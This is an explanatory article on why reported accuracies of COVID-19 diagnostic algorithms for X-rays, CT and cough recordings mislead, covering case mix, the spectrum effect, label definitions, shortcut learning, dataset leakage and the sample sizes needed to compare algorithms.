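Prevalence can't explain the rise in XCEPTION NET's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.88, which means that the cases themselves were easier. Its false alarms show why. At the same threshold, XCEPTION NET wrongly flagged 40% of patients with other pneumonias, about 23% of all Leeds controls, and about 11% of the controls whose records ruled out pneumonia. (The last two percentages are calculations from the published results, and the 11% rests on only about 150 people.)

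The positives were also easier to detect. Sensitivity rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for all ten designs, and removing controls cannot cause that, because sensitivity depends only on the positives. The Leeds patients with a recorded pneumonia status must have differed from the rest, perhaps because doctors kept fuller records on sicker patients. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, although the gap between 40% and 11% suggests that this effect was large.

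Suppose researchers test XCEPTION NET on equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, and it detects 65% of the infected. Its accuracy is 62.5% if all the uninfected people have another kind of pneumonia, and 77% if none of them do. This 14.5-point difference is almost as large as the 15-point difference between the two algorithms that Pham and colleagues could not rank.

Many test sets go further and use only controls whose X-rays show nothing wrong. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) found this in COVIDx, a popular dataset merged from public collections. Its pneumonia class included many other lung conditions, but its remaining controls were all "normal" X-rays. A patient without pneumonia may still have a scarred lung or an enlarged heart, and they note that leaving such patients out "greatly simplifies the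 classification task".

### How ill the positives are

Radiologists had graded the Granada positives by how much damage the X-ray showed, so Harkness and colleagues could count XCEPTION NET's misses at each grade:

| Grade | Positives | Missed | Detected (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No visible signs** | 76 | 99% | 1 |
| **Mild** | 100 | 94% | 6 |
| **Moderate** | 171 | 70% | 51 |
| **Severe** | 79 | 33% | 53 |

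Across all grades, the algorithm detected about 26% of cases, close to the average sensitivity of 30% in the main results. This overall figure depends heavily on how many patients of each grade the dataset includes. The same algorithm would have a sensitivity of 67% if the dataset had only severe cases and 6% if it had only mild ones.

Granada also differed in using only postero-anterior X-rays, in which the beam passes from back to front and the patient has to get into position. Staff X-ray patients from front to back if they are in isolation or too ill to get into position, and 83% of the positive training images were taken this way. The Granada set therefore leaves out the kind of patient the algorithms had mostly learned from.

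However, the threshold explains part of the low sensitivity in Granada. XCEPTION NET's specificity was about 95% there and 77% in Leeds, so its scores in Granada were lower for infected and uninfected people alike. A lower threshold would have detected more of the positives. AUROC is the fairer comparison, and it fell from 0.78 to 0.71, a much smaller decline than the drop in sensitivity from 65% to 30%.

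Scores for CT algorithms also depend on severity. *Accuracy of deep learning-based computed tomography diagnostic system for COVID-19* (Ikenoue, Kataoka and colleagues, 2021) tested Ali-M3, a program from Alibaba's research arm. Its developers had reported 99.0% accuracy on scans collected separately from people with COVID-19, people with other pneumonias and people without pneumonia. The 2021 study instead used consecutive patients at 11 Japanese hospitals who had both a swab and a CT scan because doctors suspected COVID-19. Among the 617 with symptoms, accuracy was 74% and AUROC was 0.80.

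| Patients | Infected / total | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Needing oxygen** | 97 / 223 | 89% | 58% | 0.83 |
| **Symptoms, no oxygen** (calculated from the other groups) | 192 / 394 | 77% | 75% | not given |
| **No symptoms** | 37 / 86 | 51% | 59% | 0.62 |

Sensitivity was highest in patients who needed oxygen, but specificity in that group was low, presumably because the uninfected patients had serious lung or heart disease. A test set that pairs very ill positives with healthy controls combines the high sensitivity of one hospital population with the high specificity of another, although no real ward contains both populations.

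Sensitivity also rose with time since symptoms began, from about 70% in the first days to 100% by days 10 and 11. Even these results may be too favourable for an ordinary winter, because influenza was unusually rare in Japan that season and only a few patients had another viral pneumonia.

### The spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test's accuracy by including too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Introductory accounts still tend to treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, calls them "inherently stable measures of test performance", although it adds that they can vary in practice. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the confusion to the usual definition of sensitivity, which does not specify which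 population the people with the disease come from.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains the mechanism with a simulation. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for instance, means a fasting blood sugar above a cut-off. Laboratories measure blood sugar with some error, which rarely matters for someone far from the cut-off but often puts someone close to it on the wrong side. The test's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many people are near the cut-off.

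In one simulated population, 20% of people were diseased and most people had values around a single average. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In another, also with 20% diseased, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that the separated pattern can arise in case-control studies, where researchers might find the sick in a hospital and the healthy in the community. Most of the COVID-19 algorithm papers used that design. It tends to leave out patients such as those with mild COVID-19 or another pneumonia, on whom XCEPTION NET made most of its mistakes.

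Some authors call this spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains this choice by noting that a figure from a narrow group is valid for that group. A specificity of 99% against healthy volunteers can be correct, but comparing it with a specificity measured on a hospital ward is misleading.

Sensitivity and specificity also tend to vary with prevalence, because a clinic that sees more disease usually sees different patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, a third of which showed a significant association. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. That range can't be used to adjust the scores of COVID-19 algorithms, because XCEPTION NET's specificity rose from Leeds to Granada even though prevalence also rose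 by 34 points.

### Who counts as positive

The Leeds and Granada tests also defined a positive case differently. Harkness and colleagues found no standard definition, so they consulted a radiologist, a respiratory physician and a cancer specialist. They then labelled an X-ray positive if it was taken between 14 days before and 28 days after a positive swab. (One sentence in the paper reverses these limits, but the worked cases in Harkness's thesis make the direction clear.) The Granada dataset allows only 24 hours on either side. An X-ray taken ten days after the swab is therefore positive under the Leeds rule and negative under the Granada rule.

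A long window catches early infections that the first swab missed and lungs that are still recovering, but it also labels some X-rays positive before any damage has appeared. A short window makes it more certain that the patient was infected on the day of the X-ray, but it can put people with lingering damage among the controls. A long window can also do this. On the NCCID test set, XCEPTION NET's false alarms were most frequent for X-rays taken one to five days outside the window, and some of those patients probably had visible COVID-19 damage despite their negative label. Harkness and colleagues suggest a separate category for lasting damage after an infection.

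Errors in the swab test have a similar effect. Ikenoue and colleagues recalculated Ali-M3's results assuming that RT-PCR misses some infections. Specificity rose from 68% to 81% and AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87, while sensitivity stayed at 81%. Ali-M3 had flagged 104 of the 328 patients with negative swabs, and the original specificity counts all 104 as false alarms. If RT-PCR misses one infected patient in five, about 72 of the 328 were infected. If Ali-M3 detects them as often as it detects other infected patients, it was right about 58 of the 104. That leaves 46 false alarms among 256 uninfected people, or a specificity of 82%.

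The calculation depends on the assumption that the algorithm detects the missed infections at the usual rate. That rate may be too high for patients in the first days of illness, when both the swab and the scan are likely to miss the disease.

The definition of a positive case may also explain much of the drop in Ali-M3's specificity from 99% in the developers' results to 68%. The developers had counted some patients with negative swabs as positive because their scans looked typical. Ikenoue and colleagues estimate that counting only positive swabs would have cut the developers' specificity to about 81% for the same patients and program. On that estimate, more than half of the drop comes from the definition, and differences such as patients, hospitals and scanners account for the rest. The estimate is rough because it assumes that 34% of the positives had negative swabs, a share Ikenoue and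 colleagues base on Ai and colleagues' patients in Wuhan. The true share in the developers' data could be quite different.

### Can published figures be adjusted afterwards?

Differences in prevalence are easy to adjust for, because the formulas above give accuracy and precision at any prevalence from a paper's sensitivity and specificity. Wang and colleagues' external test, for instance, had 24% positives and an accuracy of 79.3%. At the 50% prevalence of Ozkaya and colleagues' test, its accuracy would be 75%, against 98.3% for Ozkaya and colleagues. Even at the same prevalence, the two figures come from different tasks.

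Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of how much of the difference in precision can remain after such an adjustment. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. In a case-control study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, and its precision is 96%. Only 10% of patients with symptoms in the doctor's practice have a bacterial infection, and adjusting for this lowers precision to 78%. But when researchers test people from the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity 92%. Precision is then 50%, so the adjustment accounts for less than half of the drop from 96%.

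Adjusting for case mix requires separate results for each kind of patient. Overall specificity is the average of the specificities for each type of control, weighted by how common each type is. XCEPTION NET's specificity was 60% for other pneumonias and about 89% for people without pneumonia, so a hospital could expect about 75% on a ward where half the patients without COVID-19 have another pneumonia. The Granada grades allow the same calculation for sensitivity.

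A table of subgroups is enough to adjust for one characteristic at a time. But age, severity and days since first symptoms overlap, and adjusting for all of them together takes patient-level data, meaning each person's score, diagnosis and characteristics. Researchers can then use regression to estimate sensitivity and specificity for any combination, which Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend for exploring spectrum effects. If the dataset is private, only its owner can do this. Even patient-level data can't make up for kinds of patients who weren't in the test. If all the controls were healthy, researchers can't calculate how often the algorithm mistakes influenza for COVID-19.

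The literature also provides no standard way to correct scores for easy controls. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a meta-analysis of algorithms for a hip disease, compared eight studies that used healthy controls with four whose controls had other diseases. Pooled sensitivity and specificity were 89% and 93% in the studies with healthy controls and 95% and 96% in the studies with diseased controls, although healthy controls should have led to higher scores. The algorithms, hospitals and images also differed between the two groups of studies, and any of these differences could have outweighed the effect of the controls.

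Differences in the reference standard can sometimes be corrected. Researchers can make a rough correction, as Ikenoue and colleagues did, if they have an estimate of how often RT-PCR misses infections. They can also make results based on different time windows comparable by relabelling the images under a common rule, but this requires the date of each scan and swab. The Granada dataset contains neither date, so Harkness and colleagues could not apply their own definition to it. They caution that the different labels limit what the Granada results can show.

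## How can an algorithm score well without recognising the disease?

The adjustments for prevalence and case mix assume that an algorithm responds to signs of disease, but some algorithms don't. If the COVID-19 images and the controls differ in some irrelevant way, such as a letter printed in one corner, a network may use that difference to tell them apart. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease.

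Shortcuts are most likely when the positives come from one source and the negatives from another. Suppose a group downloads 500 COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and 500 controls from another, and that 90% of the images in the first collection and 5% in the second have a text marker in the corner. The marker is easier to detect than a faint haze in the lungs. A network that responds only to the marker would have 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 92.5% accuracy.

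Testing the network on a random fifth of the images, held back from training, doesn't reveal the problem, because the marker is as common among the test positives as among the training positives. Collecting more images from the same two sources doesn't help either. At a hospital that prints the marker on 60% of all its X-rays, the network would flag 60% of infected patients and 60% of everyone else, which is no better than guessing. A second network that had learned to recognise the pneumonia, and was right 80% of the time on both the merged data and the hospital's X-rays, would still rank below the first on the merged data.

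### What gives the source away

Age is the clearest example. Narin and colleagues took 50 COVID-19 X-rays from the Cohen collection, which most early papers used, and 50 healthy ones from a pneumonia dataset on the competition website Kaggle. Their network was 98% accurate. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe this test and note that the Kaggle images all show children. According to Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, the children were one to five years old, while the youngest patient in the Cohen collection was 20 and the average age was 54. A program that could only distinguish adults from small children would have classified every image correctly.

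Other features are less obvious:

- **Image size.** In COVIDx, the controls were mostly 1,024 pixels square, while one source of COVID-19 images supplied them at 299 pixels square. Developers resize everything to a common format, but enlarging a small image can leave traces.
- **Objects on the chest.** *The pitfalls of using open data*, the Leeds study of COVIDx, found disc-shaped markers throughout the COVID-19 images from one contributor. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) estimates that 30% of COVID-19 images show the leads of a heart monitor.
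- **Position.** In two Spanish datasets, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that COVID-19 was significantly more common in front-to-back X-rays, the usual view for bedridden patients.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether networks use such features. They tested models like those other groups had proposed for detecting COVID-19, and the models performed worse on new datasets. To find out why, the researchers transformed X-rays with image-generating networks, edited images by hand, and made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the result. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image (Physics World, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). The models had also learned to use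 the patient's position.

Editing an X-ray gives stronger evidence of what an algorithm relies on than a saliency map does. If moving a text marker from one X-ray to another changes the algorithm's output, the marker must affect that output, since nothing else in the image has changed.

### Classifying X-rays with the lungs hidden

Maguolo and Nanni had already shown in April 2020 how much information about an X-ray's source lies outside the lungs. They used the Cohen collection, which then had 144 frontal X-rays, the Kaggle X-rays of children, and two large American datasets, one from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and CheXpert from Stanford. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a square in the middle, up to 300 pixels wide. On a square image, the largest of these squares covers 69% of the area and hides most of the lungs. They then trained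 a neural network, AlexNet, to identify the dataset each image came from.

In a second experiment, the network had to separate Cohen images from controls, but the test controls came from a dataset it had not trained on. The lungs were still hidden, so a test free of shortcuts should give an AUROC of about 0.5.

| Controls | AUROC against Cohen images, source seen in training | AUROC against Cohen images, source not seen in training |
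|---|---|---|
| **NIH** | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| **CheXpert** | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| **Kaggle children** | 0.99 | 0.36–0.42 |

(The first column of results is for the largest black square. The range in the last row comes from two ways of dividing the Cohen images.)

For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite a well-known network that separated pneumonia from healthy lungs with an AUROC of 0.76 using whole X-rays.

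The figures below 0.5 mean that the network tended to give the children higher COVID-19 scores than it gave the COVID-19 patients. It also classified nearly every test image as COVID-19, whichever control dataset was new to it. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the Cohen images, which doctors around the world uploaded, have little in common, while each control dataset has a distinctive look. The network could therefore learn what its training controls looked like and classify everything else as COVID-19. At a new hospital, an algorithm like this would flag almost every healthy patient as having COVID-19.

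The experiment probably understates how recognisable the sources are, because the black square also hides any source marks in the middle of the image. However, AlexNet correctly identified only 88 of the 144 Cohen images, despite its high AUROC, so the edges alone don't explain accuracies of 98%. The results show that shortcuts were available in these datasets, but not which published networks used them.

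### From COVIDx to hospital X-rays

In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, the Leeds team retrained three influential algorithm designs on COVIDx to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. The team then tested them on COVIDx images kept out of training, a new mixture of public images, and X-rays from Leeds hospitals.

| Test set | X-rays | DarkCovidNet | COVID-Net | CoroNet | Accuracy from calling everything COVID-19 |
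|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COVIDx** | not given | 88% | 86% | 88% | not given |
| **New public mixture** | 3,091 | 43% | 38% | 35% | 35% |
| **Leeds** | 1,369 | 45% | 44% | 22% | 45% |

(The last column is a calculation from the number of images in each class.)

On COVIDx, the three designs scored within two percentage points of each other, and CoroNet tied for first. On the Leeds images, CoroNet scored 22%, which was 22 points behind the other two, and those two did no better than a program that labelled every X-ray COVID-19. Other pneumonias also made up 22% of the Leeds images, so CoroNet may have put nearly every image in that class.

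Shortcuts are probably part of the explanation. A clinical review of 500 saliency maps from the COVIDx test found that the networks often relied on bones and soft tissue instead of the lungs. The team also blame the children among the controls, but their own counts suggest that children had little effect here. Of the 4,347 pneumonia images in their version of COVIDx, 4,305 came from an RSNA dataset, and the team say that the children came from elsewhere, so at most 42 can have shown children.

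The classes had also changed meaning. Only 264 (6%) of the 4,305 RSNA images had originally been labelled as pneumonia. This figure probably overstates the errors, because software had extracted the original labels from written reports, while radiologists re-examined the images for RSNA. But the radiologists were marking cloudy areas in the lungs, which can have many causes, and COVIDx counted all of these images as pneumonia. A network trained on those labels learned a different task from the one it faced in Leeds.

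The Leeds X-rays were difficult even for the ten designs trained on UK hospital images, the best of which had an AUROC of only 0.78 on them. The team argue that the fall from 88% is too steep for a change of hospital alone to explain. This is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effects of shortcuts, labels and patients who are harder to diagnose.

Hasan, Alam and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of Deep Learning Methods for COVID-19 Detection Using Public Datasets*, examined the same problem by combining two popular network designs, ResNet and Xception, and training and testing the result on different arrangements of the public data. They concluded that researchers can overestimate a model's performance when the two classes come from different datasets and no independent test set is available. Their design outperformed leading alternatives on an independent test set that removed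 some of these biases, but they still warned that the results of different algorithms were hard to compare and interpret.

### The same image in several collections

An independent test set was harder to find than it seemed, because the public collections had absorbed one another. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues traced the connections as they stood in August 2020:

| Collection | Where its COVID-19 images came from | Where its controls came from |
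|---|---|---|
| **Cohen** | Articles, websites and a hospital collection from Hannover | The same sources, but only about 20 of 650 images had no finding |
| **COVID-19 Radiography Database** | Cohen, the Italian radiologists' website and 43 publications | The Kaggle children |
| **V7 Darwin** | Cohen | The Kaggle children |
| **COVIDx** | Cohen, the Radiography Database and two smaller collections | RSNA, which had taken its images from the NIH dataset |

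A developer could train a network on the Cohen collection, test it on V7 Darwin, and report an external validation on images it had been trained on. The controls overlapped too, so someone who trained on NIH images and tested on COVIDx could have had the same healthy patients in both sets.

COVIDx was also at risk of containing duplicates, because Cohen's images could enter both directly and through the Radiography Database. Its curators removed images that listed the same web address, but this would miss copies with a different address. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found two entries with different patient numbers but identically worded notes, describing a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C, a six-day history of fever and a friend with similar symptoms. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, information from the test cases reaches the algorithm during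 training, which is called leakage.

Even a moderate number of copies can change a ranking. Suppose 20 of 100 positive test images have copies in the training set. A network that classifies those 20 correctly and detects 70% of the other 80 will appear to have a sensitivity of 76%. It would rank above a network with a true sensitivity of 75% and no test images copied in its training set.

The merging continued as better data appeared. *Detection of COVID-19 in X-ray Images* used 3,616 COVID-19 images, including 2,473 from BIMCV-COVID19+, a collection from hospitals in the Valencia region. The Valencia collection is therefore not external data for a network trained on those images. Roberts and colleagues found one paper that made this kind of mistake, but readers can catch it only if the developers list their sources and someone knows what each source contains.

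*Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection*, a 2025 review, attributes the 95–100% accuracies of many early studies to test samples that developers had also used in training. It still lists a model with 100% accuracy as the most accurate in the field.

### Coughs, speech and symptoms

Algorithms that listen to recordings can have a similar problem, even when the dataset is large and everyone in it has had a laboratory test. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 papers reporting that algorithms could detect COVID-19 from sounds, 44 of them with a score above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR. Each volunteer coughed, breathed out sharply and read a sentence aloud.

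When the team split the participants at random into training and test sets, their best network had an AUROC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence. But a network could do well on this test by detecting that someone sounded ill, because infected participants were much more likely than uninfected ones to have symptoms. Many participants had joined through the national testing service, which mainly tested people with symptoms, while many of the uninfected came from a survey that sampled the population at random. As a result, symptoms and infection had a correlation of 0.66 among the participants, compared with an estimated 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected.

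To remove this advantage, Coppock and colleagues built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, balanced within every combination of age band, gender, recruitment route and reported symptoms, including cough, sore throat and shortness of breath. The AUROC fell to 0.619. Retraining the network on a similarly matched group raised it only to 0.635.

Symptoms are not a shortcut in the same sense as a text marker, because COVID-19 does cause coughs. A matched test therefore removes some information that would be useful in practice, and 0.619 is not an estimate of how the network would perform on the public. For that, the team built another test set in which 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected had symptoms:

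| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| **Recording only** | 0.733 |
| **Questionnaire on symptoms, age and similar details** | 0.757 |
| **Both** | 0.787 |

A program that used only whether a person had any symptoms would have an AUROC of 0.725 on this test set (the average of its 65% sensitivity and 80% specificity). The network's 0.733 is barely higher. Adding the recording to the questionnaire improved the result by 0.03, so the sound contained some information that the questionnaire didn't, though that information may not have been specific to COVID-19.

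The same pattern appears in another group's data. Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) collected app recordings for *Sounds of COVID-19*. Among their participants, 84% of those infected and 49% of those uninfected had symptoms. If the test set had the same shares, symptom status alone would give an AUROC of about 0.675. On that test set, Coppock and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.68 for their own network, 0.66 for Han and colleagues' network and 0.81 for a questionnaire.

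### How well do the remedies work?

Matching controls only for characteristics that researchers recorded. Coppock and colleagues suspected that the AUROC of 0.619 that remained after matching came partly from unrecorded differences, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. To check, they replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, which should have removed any sound specific to COVID-19. A simpler classifier's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. They call this suggestive but not conclusive. Matching also discards most of the data, since only 1,814 of the 67,842 participants were in the matched test set.

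For X-rays, an obvious remedy is to cut away everything except the lungs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, did this for 2,678 images from eight sources and trained three standard networks with and without cropping. They measured performance by F1:

| Network | F1 for COVID-19, whole image | F1 for COVID-19, lungs only |
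|---|---|---|
| **VGG16** | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| **ResNet50V2** | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| **InceptionV3** | 0.86 | 0.83 |

VGG16's lead of 0.08 over InceptionV3 disappeared. One possible reason, based on heat maps, is that the networks trained on whole images often responded to printed text outside the lungs. However, some of the lost performance may have come from recognising the disease. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) notes that dense patches at the edge of an infected lung can hide its boundary with the chest wall, so a cropping program could cut away diseased tissue.

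Cropping also left much of the information about an image's source in place. When Teixeira and colleagues trained networks to tell the Cohen and RSNA images apart, the best average F1 fell from 0.93 on whole images to 0.78 on cropped ones. The networks could have separated the cropped images partly by disease, since 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images came from Cohen and nearly all the normal ones from RSNA. But contrast and sharpness also differ between sources, and they affect the lungs as much as the edges of the image.

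Heat maps show where a network responds but not what it responds to. A map centred on the lungs looks reassuring even if the network is using the contrast of the image. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* that interpreting the maps is also subjective, because it depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern.

Their own approach was to test a suspected shortcut directly. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. The team trained networks to recognise collapsed lungs in CheXpert images, then tested them separately on patients with and without drains, using the same kind of controls:

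| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| **All with drains** | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| **Half with drains** | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| **None with drains** | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Drains also raised the score on the NIH images, which came from a different hospital. An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains and X-ray very ill COVID-19 patients in bed, so shortcuts based on either practice can go undetected in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues likewise concluded that testing on external data isn't enough to show that a model is reliable.

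The remaining option is to collect positives and controls from the same hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* provides some evidence that this helps. Its "detectives" are networks that are each designed to respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the controls, that property is a shortcut in the dataset. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. One of the three was from the Valencia region, where Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues had found that signs of COVID-19 were most common in patients X-rayed lying down. A dataset can therefore pass tests for sharpness and contrast shortcuts but still have one based on the patient's position.

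### Private data

An algorithm tested on a private dataset from a single hospital can't use the crudest shortcut, which is to recognise the institution an image came from. One of the three collections that passed the detectives' test was private. Maguolo and Nanni also contrast the near-perfect scores on merged data with the AUROC of 0.80 that Castiglioni and colleagues reported on a private Italian dataset. The patients differed, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap.

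But one hospital can contain several sources. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite a study in which a network identified the hospital system and department that had taken an X-ray with more than 99% accuracy. If a hospital examines suspected COVID-19 patients with a portable machine on an isolation ward and everyone else in the radiology department, a network could predict the label by recognising the machine. Differences in when scans were taken can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues' controls dated from before the outbreak, so any later change in scanner settings could have helped their network tell the two groups apart. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders can't check without the scans.

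Researchers found most of the shortcuts described here because the images were public. Maguolo and Nanni could black out the lungs, and Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues could notice the 28-year-old man who appeared twice. The shortage of similar findings about private datasets is therefore weak evidence that they are cleaner. A hospital could run the hidden-lung test on its own X-rays and publish the AUROC without releasing any images. A result well above 0.5 would suggest shortcuts outside the blacked-out area, but a result near 0.5 would not rule out shortcuts inside it.

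## How many cases does it take to tell two algorithms apart?

Two algorithms that respond to real signs of disease can still get different scores by chance, even on the same kind of patients, because a test set is only a sample. If an algorithm were tested on another 100 infected patients from the same hospital, it would miss a few more or a few fewer. This variation, called sampling error, shrinks as the number of cases grows.

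### The margin of error on one score

If an algorithm detects a share *p* of *n* positive cases, a 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity is roughly:

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

If researchers repeated the test many times on new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The formula also works for specificity, with *n* as the number of negatives.

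The test sets in Chen, Ji and colleagues' table of 70 models had an average of 96 COVID-19 cases. A sensitivity of 90% on 96 cases has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 96), or 6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 84% and 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Most of the test sets had fewer than 96 cases, because a few large ones raise the average. The median among the 65 with a stated number was 47 cases, which gives a margin of about 9 points.

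Five of the X-ray models in the table had only 10 COVID-19 images in their test sets. If an algorithm detects all 10, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. Wilson's interval works better for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%:

{*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]} / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If an algorithm detects 10 out of 10 cases, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 72% to 100%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives 69% to 100%. An algorithm with a true sensitivity of 70% would detect all 10 cases about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

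*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for calculating confidence intervals by simulating thousands of test sets from the results of 19 models on 12 classification tasks. For accuracy, Wilson's interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time even with 10 cases, while the simple formula performed poorly. With 10 cases, the typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points took about 250 cases.

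Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease, so a study also needs many more patients than positive cases. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, calculate that if 20% of patients have the disease, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 692 patients, about 138 of them positive.

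These intervals assume that the cases are a random sample of the patients of interest, which images gathered from websites are not. They also apply to only one finished program. Retraining the same network on a different part of the data produces a slightly different program with a different score. *COVIDGR dataset and COVID-SDNet methodology for predicting COVID-19* (2020), which introduced the Granada dataset, objected to the results of two early networks, COVID-Net and COVID-CAPS, because their developers had tested them on a single division of the data.

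### Why a shared test set needs fewer cases

Suppose one algorithm has a true sensitivity of 90% and another 95%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), using a test that would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. If they test the algorithms on separate groups of patients, the number of positives each algorithm needs is:

*n* = {1.96 × √[2*m*(1 − *m*)] + 0.84 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]}² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

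Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities and *m* is their average. Each algorithm needs 435 positives, or 870 in total, which matches Monti and colleagues' example for two accuracies of 90% and 95%. Only three of the 65 test sets in Chen, Ji and colleagues' table had that many, and one of those, from Ozkaya and colleagues, consisted of image patches. With 96 positives each, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 26%.

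If both algorithms classify the same patients, a patient with faint signs is difficult for both, and much of the luck of the draw cancels out. The number of positives then depends on *d*, the share of them on which the algorithms disagree. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses the standard formula to compare two screening questionnaires:

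*n* = {1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √[*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²]}² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Disagreement between the algorithms | Positives needed, all shared |
|---|---|
| **5%** (the better one detects everything the other does) | about 155 |
| **9%** | about 280 |
| **14%** (their errors are unrelated) | about 440 |

(The ends of the range follow from the limits in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*.)

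If the two algorithms disagree on 9% of positives, with the better one alone detecting 7% of all positives and the other alone detecting 2%, about 280 shared positives are enough to tell them apart. That is less than a third of the 870 needed with separate groups. Even if the algorithms' errors are unrelated, sharing the cases halves the total. In a hospital population like the one in Leeds, where 16% of X-rays were positive, 280 positives would require about 1,750 X-rays.

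The calculation assumes that each positive comes from a different patient, that the developers fixed the thresholds in advance, and that the true sensitivities are 90% and 95%. The 9% is also an assumption, because papers rarely report how often two algorithms disagree. Researchers have to guess the rate or run a pilot.

A pilot can be a weak guide to sample size. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of diagnostic chatbots in intensive care, the two leading models disagreed on 11 of the 30 pilot cases. The researchers planned for a difference of 18 points and calculated that they needed 156 cases. But the disagreements split seven to four, a difference of three cases in 30, or 10 points, and detecting a difference that small would require about 440 cases.

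### Testing the difference

McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two algorithms on the same cases. It uses only the cases on which they disagree, since the others don't favour either algorithm. Suppose two algorithms classify the same 200 positives. (The counts are invented.)

| | B detects | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A detects** | 176 | 14 | 190 |
| **A misses** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
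| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

If the algorithms were equally good, each of the 18 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would be about 3%. When there are more disagreements, researchers can use a formula instead. Here it gives (14 − 4)² / (14 + 4) = 5.6, which is above 3.84, the value that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for surgeons, points out that ordinary tests ignore the pairing. Such a test would treat these results as coming from two separate groups of 200 patients and give a probability of about 6%, missing the difference at the usual 5% level.

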